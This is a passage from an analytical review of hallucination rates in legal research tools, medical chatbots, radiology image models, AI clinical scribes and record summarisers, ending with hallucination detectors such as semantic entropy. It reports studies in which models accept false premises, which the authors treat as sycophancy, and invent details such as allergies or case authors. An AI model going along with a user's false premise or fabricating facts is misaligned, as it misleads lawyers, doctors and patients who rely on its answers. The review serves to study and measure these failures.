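The legal products that Magesh and colleagues tested are closed, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether an error came from the search or from the model. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) compared systems with known parts, combining two search methods with four language models. One search method, BM25, ranks passages mainly by the words they share with the question, while the other, E5, ranks them by similarity of meaning. They tested the systems on 317 questions with expert-validated answers. About half the questions were in English and concerned the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The rest were in French and concerned Luxembourg's civil code.

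The study split each answer into factual claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or did not support it.

| System | Law | Claims per answer | Claim-level rate | Answer-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with BM25 | GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5 with BM25 | Civil code | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 with E5 | GDPR | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with E5 | GDPR | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% |
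| Llama 3.1 8B with E5 | Civil code | 5.7 | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with BM25 | Civil code | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% |

With BM25, GPT-5 had similar claim-level rates on the two laws, but its answer-level rate was more than twice as high on the GDPR because it wrote much longer answers there. With E5, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had a higher claim-level rate on the civil code than on the GDPR, but a much smaller share of its civil code answers contained a hallucination, probably because they made fewer claims. Across most of the systems, an answer with any hallucination usually had just one, with rare exceptions such as a GPT-5 answer that had nine.

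The search method mattered as much as the model. On the GDPR questions, replacing BM25 with E5 raised GPT-5's answer-level rate from 20.1% to 36.2% but lowered GPT-4's from 30.9% to 20.1%. So a law firm can't infer a product's reliability from which model it uses alone.

Das and colleagues also sorted the questions by whether a legal expert, a civil officer or an ordinary citizen might ask them, though no real citizens took part. In 12 of the 16 combinations of system and law, the hallucination rate was lower for citizens' questions than for experts' questions. GPT-5 with BM25, for example, hallucinated in 23% of its answers to experts' questions about the GDPR and in none of its answers to the 20 citizens' questions. The citizens' questions were mostly simple ones, such as the age at which a child can consent to data processing. The researchers still conclude that questions from non-experts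 are particularly difficult, and the results for some systems fit that conclusion. On the civil code, Llama 3.1 8B with BM25 hallucinated in 26% of its answers to experts' questions and 80% of its answers to citizens' questions.

To check their results, Das and colleagues tested six of the systems on 142 new questions written by an outside lawyer. GPT models again hallucinated less than Llama in most comparisons, but the order among the GPT systems changed, which makes the ranking a poor basis for choosing a product. GPT-5 with BM25 had been best or tied for best on the original questions. On the new ones, it hallucinated in 22.5% of its GDPR answers and 33.8% of its civil code answers, compared with 4.2% and 8.5% for GPT-4 with E5, the best system on those questions.

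### Patients' questions

Medical tests show an even wider range of error rates. Cao, Liang and colleagues (2026) reported rates at the low end in *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*. They tested six leading models from mid-2026: ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three Chinese models. They asked each model 36 questions about a disease in which bone tissue in the hip dies, once in English and once in Chinese. The questions came from clinical guidelines, search trends and social media. Models with built-in web search could use it.

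Two orthopaedic specialists compared the answers with clinical guidelines, without knowing which model had written each one. They found hallucinations in 8 of 432 answers (1.9%). No model had more than two in either language, and no answer was seriously unsafe. The specialists also found 24 minor omissions that affected safety, three times the number of hallucinations, which fits the earlier evidence that AI systems leave things out more often than they make things up.

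These results are much better than those from the older legal tests, but the questions were common ones about one disease with published guidelines. The samples are also too small to distinguish between the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no hallucinations in 72 answers, but a model with a true hallucination rate of 4% would get the same result about one time in twenty.

Allaf and Ozcan published their orthodontic test a month earlier and found hallucinations in 89.8% of answers. This rate was far higher than in Cao and colleagues' test, largely because that test included only questions patients usually ask. Comparing the two rates would therefore reveal almost nothing about whether AI is safer in orthopaedics than in orthodontics.

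Many medical studies don't count hallucinations. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of language models in dementia care and found that only two had counted hallucinations. In one, clinicians found nothing fabricated in ChatGPT's answers to 60 Reddit posts by caregivers. In the other, researchers had models extract memory test results from patients' notes. GPT-4 made up three scores and Llama 2 made up 27, but the researchers had produced the reference answers by correcting GPT-4's output, which gave GPT-4 an advantage.

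### Medical images

Language models that accept images as well as text have done very badly at reading scans. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) showed seven models 180 images from a German hospital, divided equally between X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Each model assessed every image twice, once with only a request for the most likely diagnosis and once with the patient's age, sex and symptoms. Two radiologists checked the resulting 2,520 assessments for findings that were not in the image.

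The systems reported at least one fabricated finding in 74.4% of the assessments and made the right diagnosis in 17.3%. Gemini 2.0 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 51.7%, and Perplexity AI the highest, at 82.8%. The systems confused one body part or type of scan with another much less often (4.6%). A radiologist would spot that kind of mistake at once, whereas a fabricated finding can look reasonable. In 70% of the cases where the systems had to explain their diagnosis, the findings they described were consistent with it, whether or not those findings were real.

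Adding the patient's details reduced the rate of fabricated findings from 81.4% to 67.4% and raised diagnostic accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0%. The systems may have improved without interpreting the image any better, since their explanations often gave the symptoms or the patient's age as reasons for the diagnosis and sometimes included nothing specific from the image. A doctor who uses such a system for a second opinion may therefore get a guess based on the doctor's own notes.

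The test was easier than real radiology in that two radiologists had picked the single image that best showed the disease, but harder in that a radiologist normally has a whole series of images to look through. The systems tested date from between December 2024 and March 2025. Von der Stück and colleagues cite a later examination in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76% on radiology board questions, above the human average of 72.9%. However, exam questions provide much more structure than just a scan. GPT-4o scored 59% on one set of board questions with images, but only 19.9% when another study asked it to diagnose from images alone.

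### Accepting a false premise

The clearest pattern in both law and medicine is that models often answer a false-premise question as if the premise were true. Dahl and colleagues asked models about dissenting opinions by judges who had not dissented, and about the year in which a court overruled a case that had never been overruled. GPT-4 accepted the invented dissent for 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals cases, and the invented overruling for 53%. PaLM 2 accepted nearly every false premise.

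In medicine, Omar and colleagues (2025) put one invented clinical detail, such as a nonexistent blood test, into each prompt. A good answer would point out the false detail. According to Adiniaev and colleagues, models instead gave detailed responses to fabricated clinical inputs in up to 82% of cases. This is the worst result, not an average, but a doctor can easily introduce a false detail by mistyping a drug name or copying an error from an old letter.

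Dahl and colleagues treat this behaviour as a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. They also point out that following the prompt is not always wrong. An AI scribe should record what a patient said even if the patient was mistaken, because the note has to match the conversation, whereas a legal assistant should correct a user's mistake. Training a model to stick closely to the text it is given may therefore help with the first task and hurt with the second.

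Llama 2 was an exception to this pattern. It accepted almost none of the false premises about court cases, but often because it answered that the real case or judge did not exist. The scoring counted these answers as successes, so a system that rejected every question would have got full marks. A test also needs questions with true premises to detect such a system. Llama 2 did worst of the four models on those questions.

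Legal research products are an encouraging exception. Magesh and colleagues found that the products were more accurate on the 22 false-premise questions than on any other type. When one question contained an outdated assumption about the deadline for a whistleblower's claim, Lexis+ AI explained the mistake and cited the current statute. A search can find the law that contradicts the user. But the grading was also more lenient on these questions, the only ones where a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources counted as correct.

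Retrieval doesn't reliably solve the problem, though. One of Das and colleagues' questions asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR doesn't require this, but many systems answered as if it did. GPT-5 with BM25 had no hallucinations on the 13 false-premise questions in the original set, but on the larger set by the outside lawyer, it hallucinated on 30.8% of the false-premise questions about the GDPR and 32.3% of those about the civil code. All six systems did worse on false-premise questions than on general research questions about the GDPR, and four of the six did so on the civil code.

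This weakness matters most for people without a lawyer, because they are more likely to start from a mistaken idea of the law and less likely to notice when an AI's answer is based on it.

### Inventing rare details

Models also tend to supply a specific detail when they don't have the right one. GPT-4 named the wrong author for about 80% of Supreme Court opinions and more than 90% of those from lower courts. Llama 2 attributed far too many opinions to Joseph Story, a famous nineteenth-century justice, and PaLM 2 named his contemporary John McLean too often. A wrong answer may therefore sound right because the name is familiar.

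The same thing happens with citations, page numbers and findings on scans. The drafting experiment suggests that models can improve. The GPT-4o models fabricated far fewer citations than GPT-3.5 even though they cited more obscure cases, so obscurity makes errors more likely but not unavoidable.

### Changes in wording

A small change in the question can greatly change the error rate. When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for any quotation from a case, it gave a false one for 23% of Supreme Court cases and almost none of the lower-court cases. When they put a few sample questions and answers before the request, the rate rose to 100% at every court level. GPT-3.5 can't have memorised thousands of district court opinions, so it had probably been declining to answer, and the samples led it to produce a quotation every time. A user who pastes in an example of the desired output may unknowingly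 cause the same effect.

The language of the answer can matter too. In the test by Cao and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 gave answers with a minor safety omission in one of 36 cases in English and five of 36 in Chinese. There were four hallucinations in each language.

Most legal tests use clear questions with the relevant facts in a sensible order. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that a lawyer has done much of the work by that point, so the scores show the best a model can do. Self-represented litigants often bury the important facts in a long story or leave them out. To imitate this, Lou and Shin took 100 multiple-choice questions from a law exam benchmark and added typos or irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery.

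Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the models changed. This was a small experiment on three cheap, already old OpenAI models, and it measured wrong answers in general, not hallucinations specifically. Stronger models may well cope better with typing errors. But the scenery was a mild test, because it was clearly not evidence. An angry paragraph about a landlord's past behaviour would be much harder to separate from the relevant facts.

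### From test scores to real use

Test results go out of date quickly. LexisNexis released a new version of Lexis+ AI soon after Magesh and colleagues finished testing the old one in April 2024. In June 2026, UNC Law Library still quoted their range of 17% to 33% as evidence of how often legal research systems hallucinate. The figures were correct for the products of spring 2024 but are not evidence about the ones lawyers use today. Even the test by Cao and colleagues, which appeared in October 2026, covers models that already have successors.

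The overall rate also depends on the mix of questions. Dahl and colleagues sampled cases evenly across years and regions, so obscure old cases counted for more than they would in a lawyer's normal work. False-premise questions made up 4% of Das and colleagues' original set but more than a third of the outside lawyer's GDPR questions. The companies that hold records of users' questions have not published the share of such questions in real use. These tests are therefore more reliable for finding which questions cause errors than for predicting how many errors a law firm or hospital will see.

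These tests also don't measure the harm that wrong answers cause. Most count every error equally. A lawyer can correct the wrong author of an opinion in seconds, and the argument may not depend on it, but a model that states the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided could lead the lawyer to advise a client to bring a hopeless case. Severity grades like those in the orthodontic and hip disease studies help, but they are an expert's judgment of what could happen. None of the tests followed an answer to a real client or patient to see whether anyone believed it, checked it or acted on it.

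## Audits of clinical notes written by AI

Auditors compare an AI-written clinical note with a recording or transcript of the consultation, because every consultation is different and there is no answer key. They find hallucinations by looking for statements in the note that the transcript doesn't support, and omissions by looking for important facts in the transcript that are missing from the note.

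Most AI scribes use speech recognition software to turn the conversation into a transcript, then a language model to turn the transcript into a note. An audit that starts from the software's transcript will miss any speech recognition errors.

### Invented sentences in transcripts

The best-known evidence on speech recognition concerns Whisper, a model that OpenAI released in 2022. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these additions were harmful, for example because they contained violence or implied false authority. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026)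 reports that the rate was higher in recordings with long pauses. Medical consultations also contain pauses, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest.

Whisper predicts its transcript one token at a time, much as a chatbot writes an answer, so it can produce a fluent sentence from silence or background noise. Researchers have since tested this with audio that contains no speech, so any text counts as a hallucination. Barański and colleagues (2025) found that a later version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of such clips. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) reported 86.88% for the same version in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the clips each team chose and how they ran the test.

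The problem is at least partly fixable. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that retraining parts of the model cut hallucinations on non-speech audio by more than 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the model's internal signals and cut the hallucination rate they had measured from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy. Other speech recognisers have the same weakness. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that, in a test on noise, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files, compared with 4.5% for the researchers' own model. None of these results shows how often a current scribe invents a sentence during a real consultation, where people are speaking most of the time.

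Many transcript errors never reach the note. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated consultations to five scribes. Four produced full transcripts, with an average of 13.9 significant errors each, but only 19.5% of these errors affected the note. The language model may correct some mistakes from context, but it seems to do this less well with drug names, since many medication errors in the notes appeared to come from the transcript.

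### Reading notes sentence by sentence

Asgari and colleagues carried out the largest manual audit of AI-written notes, which found the hallucination rate of 1.47% and omission rate of 3.45% given earlier. They tested 18 versions of a note-writing system, each on 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations, producing 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Fifty doctors checked the sentences against the transcripts, two doctors to each sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The researchers classed an error as major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

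The doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences, of which 84 (44%) were major. Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations and errors of negation 30%. They also found that the notes left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. Of these omissions, 286 (17%) were major, more than three times the number of major hallucinations.

There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, or 3.8 per note compared with 0.4. The headline omission rate is only a little over twice the hallucination rate because it is a share of transcript sentences, while the hallucination rate is a share of note sentences, and the transcripts were almost four times as long as the notes.

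A rate of 1.47% also sounds much lower than it would as a share of notes. The average note had 29 sentences, so if errors occurred independently:

**share of notes with a hallucination = 1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%**

But the errors weren't independent. One version of the system, which extracted facts from the transcript before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in just 25 notes. Another produced nine in 25 notes. Treating the worst version separately lowers the estimate from 35% to about 31%, and it would fall further if some consultations were harder to summarise than others or if one misunderstanding caused errors in several sentences. The share of notes containing a hallucination can't be higher than 36%, because those 54 hallucinations affected at most 25 notes and the other 137 affected at most 137.

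Asgari and colleagues are all affiliated with Tortus AI, which develops AI scribes, and were testing their own system. The 1.47% is an average over every version they tried, including the one with 54 hallucinations, which they rejected, so it doesn't describe any product a hospital could buy.

### An audit of three commercial scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have no scribe of their own but may benefit if hospitals decide that scribes need more checking. They ran 142 consultations through the scribes and collected 565 notes. Scribe A wrote two notes for each consultation, using different templates. Fifty-seven of the consultations were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, from the same collection that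 Asgari and colleagues used. Another 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the researchers wrote the remaining 40 themselves.

AI models did most of the auditing. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 check every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then checked each of these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if there was any defensible reason to do so. GPT-5.4 settled their disagreements.

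Only 618 candidates remained, from 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%; 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The number of separate mistakes is lower because several passes could find the same one. Fox and colleagues estimate about 265, although another way of matching duplicates gives between 352 and 529.

The table shows the five largest groups of errors and one unusual small group.

| Error | Findings | Separate errors (estimate) | Consultations | Example |
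|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 47 | 33 | A patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. |
| Invented identity | 93 | 49 | 34 | The patient's name was inaudible, and Scribe C supplied "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 32 | 22 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave only the advice that followed. |
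| Invented dates | 44 | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" became 9 August 2026. |
| History written up as examination | 42 | 13 | 10 | The note of a telephone call described a rash under "physical examination". |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 2 | 1 | The doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately chose a brace instead, but the note recorded the splint as applied. |

Some notes left out the patient's allergy status even though the doctor had asked about it. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but Scribe B recorded an allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Other audits found similar mistakes. Two of the scribes that Anderson and colleagues tested left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy, and a scribe in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*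 recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. In an outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, including false drug allergies. That figure doesn't measure how many notes contained errors.

Invented identities and dates may be less common in hospitals. None of the three scribes had access to a patient record, which would usually supply the patient's name, sex and appointment date. Excluding these two types of error, the share of affected notes falls to 24.8%. But scribes could still cause harm by filling gaps with invented details when the audio is unclear and the record lacks the missing information.

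In the telephone call about the rash, the doctor said that an examination would normally come next but wasn't possible, yet Scribe C recorded one. The scribes also recorded planned actions as completed, such as an ECG that reception still had to book.

The thumb splint didn't fit any of the published categories of scribe error. The doctor did mention it, so Scribe A hadn't invented it, and a checker that only searched the transcript for the words would find them and miss the error. All 11 findings came from one consultation, so they show that such errors can happen but not how often.

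Scribe A had errors in 21.3% of its notes, Scribe B in 40.4% and Scribe C in 42.3%. Scribe A was given written transcripts while B and C were given audio recordings, so these figures don't show that A is the best product. The overall rate also depends on the mix of consultations, because 43.4% of notes from the British recordings had errors, compared with 18.3% from the scenarios in which the researchers had planted traps. The traps therefore did not raise the overall rate.

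Two clinicians checked samples of the candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had upheld. A doctor on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12. This suggests that few of the 618 findings were false alarms. However, the clinicians also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. The models may have rejected many real errors, or the clinicians may have tended to accept whatever they were asked to check.

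### How the instruction changes the error rate

Fox and colleagues then measured how much their result depended on the standard of proof. They had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 of the candidate errors, from 115 notes, again with the same evidence and settings but a different instruction. They had originally instructed the model to reject a candidate if it could defend doing so. This time they instructed it to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want a correction, even a minor one, before the note entered the record.

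| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The measured error rate for the same notes was therefore 28% or 97%, depending on the instruction. It also depended on the model. Under the stricter instruction, GPT-5.5 alone found errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 alone. Neither percentage is the true rate, but the lower one is closer to the share of notes with an error that is hard to dispute, and the higher one is closer to the share that a careful doctor would edit before signing.

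Under the strict instruction, the models were also more likely to uphold errors that are easy to prove. They upheld 32.2% of the wrong doses and measurements and 24.6% of the fabrications, but only 6.1% of the omissions, because a reviewer can nearly always argue that a missing fact didn't need to be in the note. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, a quarter of the facts reported missing appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor who looks for an allergy under "Allergies" may still miss it if the scribe has put it in the history.

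The experiment changed only the review of candidates, not the search for them. Claude Opus 5 had already discarded 7,780 candidates as unimportant, and nobody checked those. The researchers also ran the main review only once, so the results don't show how much the count would vary between runs.

Fox and colleagues cite two studies by scribe vendors in which the measured error rate depended on how the notes were reviewed. In one, the share of notes flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers stopped counting reasonable clinical inferences as hallucinations. The unspoken diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy in the summaries of doctors' calls is an inference of this kind. In the other, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of a set of notes, while clinicians working without it found them in 6.2% of the same notes.

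NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but Fox and colleagues found no official standard for measuring it, so a low rate may only mean that the supplier defined error narrowly. Hospitals can avoid this problem by running the same audit on every product they are considering. For all 565 notes, the model calls cost about $530. A small sample won't be enough to choose between similar products, though, because even 115 notes gave a confidence interval of roughly 21% to 37%.

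### Why other audits disagree

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, gives a range of hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6% across such studies. The lowest figure matches the sentence-level rate from Asgari and colleagues, so part of this range probably comes from differences in what each study counted. Audits of AI scribes also differ in what they count.

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, had medical residents and researchers read 11 scripts aloud to two commercial AI scribes. The scripts came from real outpatient visits. The residents, who had played the doctors, then looked for errors in the 44 draft notes.

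In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (2024), Kernberg, Gold and Mohan tested a chatbot instead of a scribe. They gave ChatGPT-4 professional transcripts of 14 simulated consultations, along with a one-line request for a note, and graded the results against a list of key facts for each case. Anderson and colleagues, including Gold and Mohan, later used the same consultations and lists to grade their five scribes.

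*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot with 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis. Participants rated 356 draft notes of their own consultations with real patients. They had no recordings to check the notes against, but usually rated them on the same day.

| Audit | Main result | Omissions as a share of all errors |
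|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences | 90% (calculated from their counts) |
| Kernberg and colleagues | 23.6 errors per consultation | 86.3% |
| Biro and colleagues | Errors in 70% of notes | 83% and 54% for the two scribes |
| Anderson and colleagues | 26.3% of key facts missing or wrong | 76.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | Errors in 31.3% of notes | 23.1% |
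| Taylor and colleagues | Omissions in 18% of notes, hallucinations in 11.5% | Not reported |

The main results can't be ranked because they use different units. The last column uses the same kind of percentage throughout, and Fox and colleagues' figure there is far below the others, largely because their models rejected so many omissions. If the models had upheld omissions as often as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest category.

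How auditors search for errors probably also matters. Auditors who work from a list of key facts will notice every missing fact, but an invented fact isn't on the list, so they have to spot it themselves. This could explain part of the high share of omissions in the audits by Kernberg and Anderson. Fox and colleagues compared two reviewing models and found that the share of omissions was 22.3% with one and 33.9% with the other, a difference too small to account for the whole gap.

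Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between products. The same people reviewed both scribes in the study by Biro and colleagues, yet the share of omissions differed by 29 percentage points. In the test by Anderson and colleagues, the best scribe misstated or omitted 16.7% of the key facts, compared with 46.1% for the worst, which was the only free one. The free scribe also made the most dangerous mistake. The doctor had ordered immediate admission and a specific antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia and sepsis, but the scribe wrote that the doctor would only consider admission and would wait to confirm an infection before starting antibiotics.

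The shared set of consultations also allows a rough comparison over time. ChatGPT-4 made 23.6 errors per consultation, and the five scribes averaged 16.4 about a year later, even though they worked from audio while ChatGPT-4 had a clean transcript. Buyers can learn more from comparisons like these, within one audit or between audits that share their cases and grading, than from the headline rates.

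Taylor and colleagues found omissions in 18% of notes, and Fox and colleagues found them in 15.4%. Both figures are probably too low, because the doctors at Davis could report an omission only if they remembered the missing fact, and Fox and colleagues' models rejected most of the omissions they reviewed. The similarity between the figures may therefore be a coincidence. The Davis doctors rated errors in 5.3% of the notes as a serious risk if nobody corrected them, but they were volunteers and most rated fewer notes than the researchers had asked for.

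Smaller audits also found that omissions are common. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven products on eight scenarios and found that omissions were the main type of error. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions in the output of all six products it compared, though its reviewers rated the notes as good or excellent. The exception is the scribe that recorded the prawn allergy wrongly, which used video as well as sound to take simulated medication histories. Only 10 of its 46 errors were omissions, presumably because a camera can pick up details on a medicine's packaging that nobody reads aloud.

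### Errors in doctors' own notes

Most of these audits don't include notes by humans, so they can't show whether an AI scribe makes the medical record better or worse. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared notes that an AI scribe and doctors wrote from recordings of the same 97 real outpatient visits. Specialists who didn't know which notes were which flagged hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the doctors' notes.

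Reviewers reported made-up content in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the doctors' notes. The doctors' rate makes the scribe's less alarming. It also suggests that the reviewers used a broad definition, since they answered only a yes-or-no question about whether any inaccuracy came from made-up content. The difference of 11 percentage points is therefore more informative than either rate. The scribe's notes were more thorough but wordier, and reviewers preferred them 47% of the time, compared with 39% for the doctors' notes.

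The doctors wrote their notes from recordings and had never met the patients, which differs somewhat from normal practice. A doctor who was in the room can add things that nobody said aloud, such as the patient's pallor, and an audit against the transcript would wrongly flag them. Only one doctor wrote the notes in each specialty, so the 20% may partly reflect five doctors' habits. Suki, which makes the scribe, employed some of the researchers, but they published a result that favoured the doctors on accuracy.

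Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that human-written notes contain at least one error and four omissions on average. The AI notes in their own study averaged 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones. This suggests that AI notes may be no worse, but different reviewers produced the two sets of figures, using different definitions. The experiment by Fox and colleagues is also a reason not to draw strong conclusions from a gap of that size.

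### Summaries of existing records

Hospitals also use language models to summarise patients' existing records. The earlier notes in these records may be very long and may contain errors. Bodanki and colleagues (2026), at Mount Sinai in New York, evaluated one such tool from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the researchers collected 706 summaries from a seven-hospital system and built an automated detector that split each summary into single claims. The detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims in 671 summaries as hallucinations.

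The title of the Yesil Science article is misleading, because 12% is the share of claims that were flagged, not the share of summaries that were bad. Each summary contained about 60 claims, so the average summary had seven flags. If errors were independent, almost every summary would contain at least one.

The 11.79% rate also depends on the detector's accuracy. In a validation test of only 295 claims from five summaries, the detector agreed with doctors on all but nine (96.95%). If all nine were false alarms and the detector made them at the same rate elsewhere (3% of claims), about a quarter of its flags would be wrong. If they were missed errors, the true rate would be higher.

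The tool used an average of only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. A trial registration on Syfrah gives a limit of 24,000 characters or 30 notes for Epic's summary tool, which may explain the low figure. Yesil Science describes this as ignoring more than 94% of the record, though the share of important facts left out may be smaller because hospital notes repeat a great deal. Fox and colleagues cite research that found 54% to 78% duplication between successive notes. The danger is that the tool misses a fact that appears only in an old note, such as a reaction to an anaesthetic ten years ago. Checking the summary against only the notes the tool selected would not reveal the omission.

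Doctors' opinions of such tools are mixed. In a survey by Bodanki and colleagues, 97.8% of clinicians found Epic's tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians rated 75 of 208 summaries from a tool built into the patient record negatively.

The output also varied from one attempt to the next. When Epic's tool generated a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Kernberg and colleagues had found similar variation in ChatGPT-4. When it wrote three notes on the same consultation, only 53% of the key facts were right in all three. A doctor who generates a new summary will therefore have to check it even after checking the earlier one.

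## Trials of automatic detectors

A hospital or law firm would want to catch a hallucination before anyone signs the document. Researchers have tried four main ways of doing this automatically: comparing a model's answers when it is asked the same question several times, examining the model's internal activity, checking each claim against a source, and using another language model to judge the text.

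Many detectors give each answer a risk score instead of labelling it right or wrong. Researchers usually sum up their performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on where the user sets the threshold for a warning, so a hospital can't learn from it how many errors the detector will catch or how many false alarms it will raise.

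### Agreement between repeated answers

A model that has to guess will often give a different answer when someone repeats the question. Semantic entropy, the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The software puts the same question to the model several times (ten in the main experiments), with some randomness in the choice of words. It then compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Finally, it calculates the entropy of the groups:

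**semantic entropy = −Σ p log p**

Here p is the share of answers in a group, and Σ means summing over all the groups. Suppose a chatbot is asked for a maximum dose ten times and answers 20 mg six times, 40 mg three times and 80 mg once. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90 nats. Ten identical answers would form one group with p = 1, and because the logarithm of 1 is 0, the entropy would be zero. Ten different answers would give 2.30, the maximum. A hospital could have the chatbot decline to answer whenever the entropy exceeds a threshold. The score doesn't show which answer is right, and the six that agree may well be wrong.

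Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for predicting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording. For one of the life-science questions, Farquhar and colleagues repeatedly asked Llama 2 what the protein STARD10 does. It gave a different function each time, from organising the cell's skeleton to regulating fat metabolism, and the entropy was correctly high. The step that groups answers by meaning can cause false alarms. Some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998 and others just to 1998, and the software treated these as different answers.

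This method can't detect systematic errors. If a guideline changed after the model's training, the model may give the old dose all ten times, and the entropy is then zero, as it would be for a correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's default answer and that answer is wrong. The method also misses errors that fall outside this definition. A model that gave the same wrong answer 95% of the time would meet the definition only about 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵), even though its entropy would usually be close to zero.

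Legal questions seem to produce many errors that a model repeats when asked again. When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same questions about court cases repeatedly, its answers agreed with each other more often than they were correct.

Repeated answers also cost money, since ten answers require about ten times as much generated text as one and up to 45 pairwise comparisons. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports that a Bayesian way of estimating entropy needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance. *VIHD* (2026) adapts entropy-based detection to questions about medical images. The software collects one set of answers with the full image and another with parts of the model's image data masked, then calculates entropy from both sets combined. Masking has little effect on answers about the type of scan but can change answers about details.

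### Classifiers that read internal activity

While a language model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Researchers can record the hidden states for thousands of answers already marked right or wrong, then train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The trained classifier then needs only one answer to produce a risk score.

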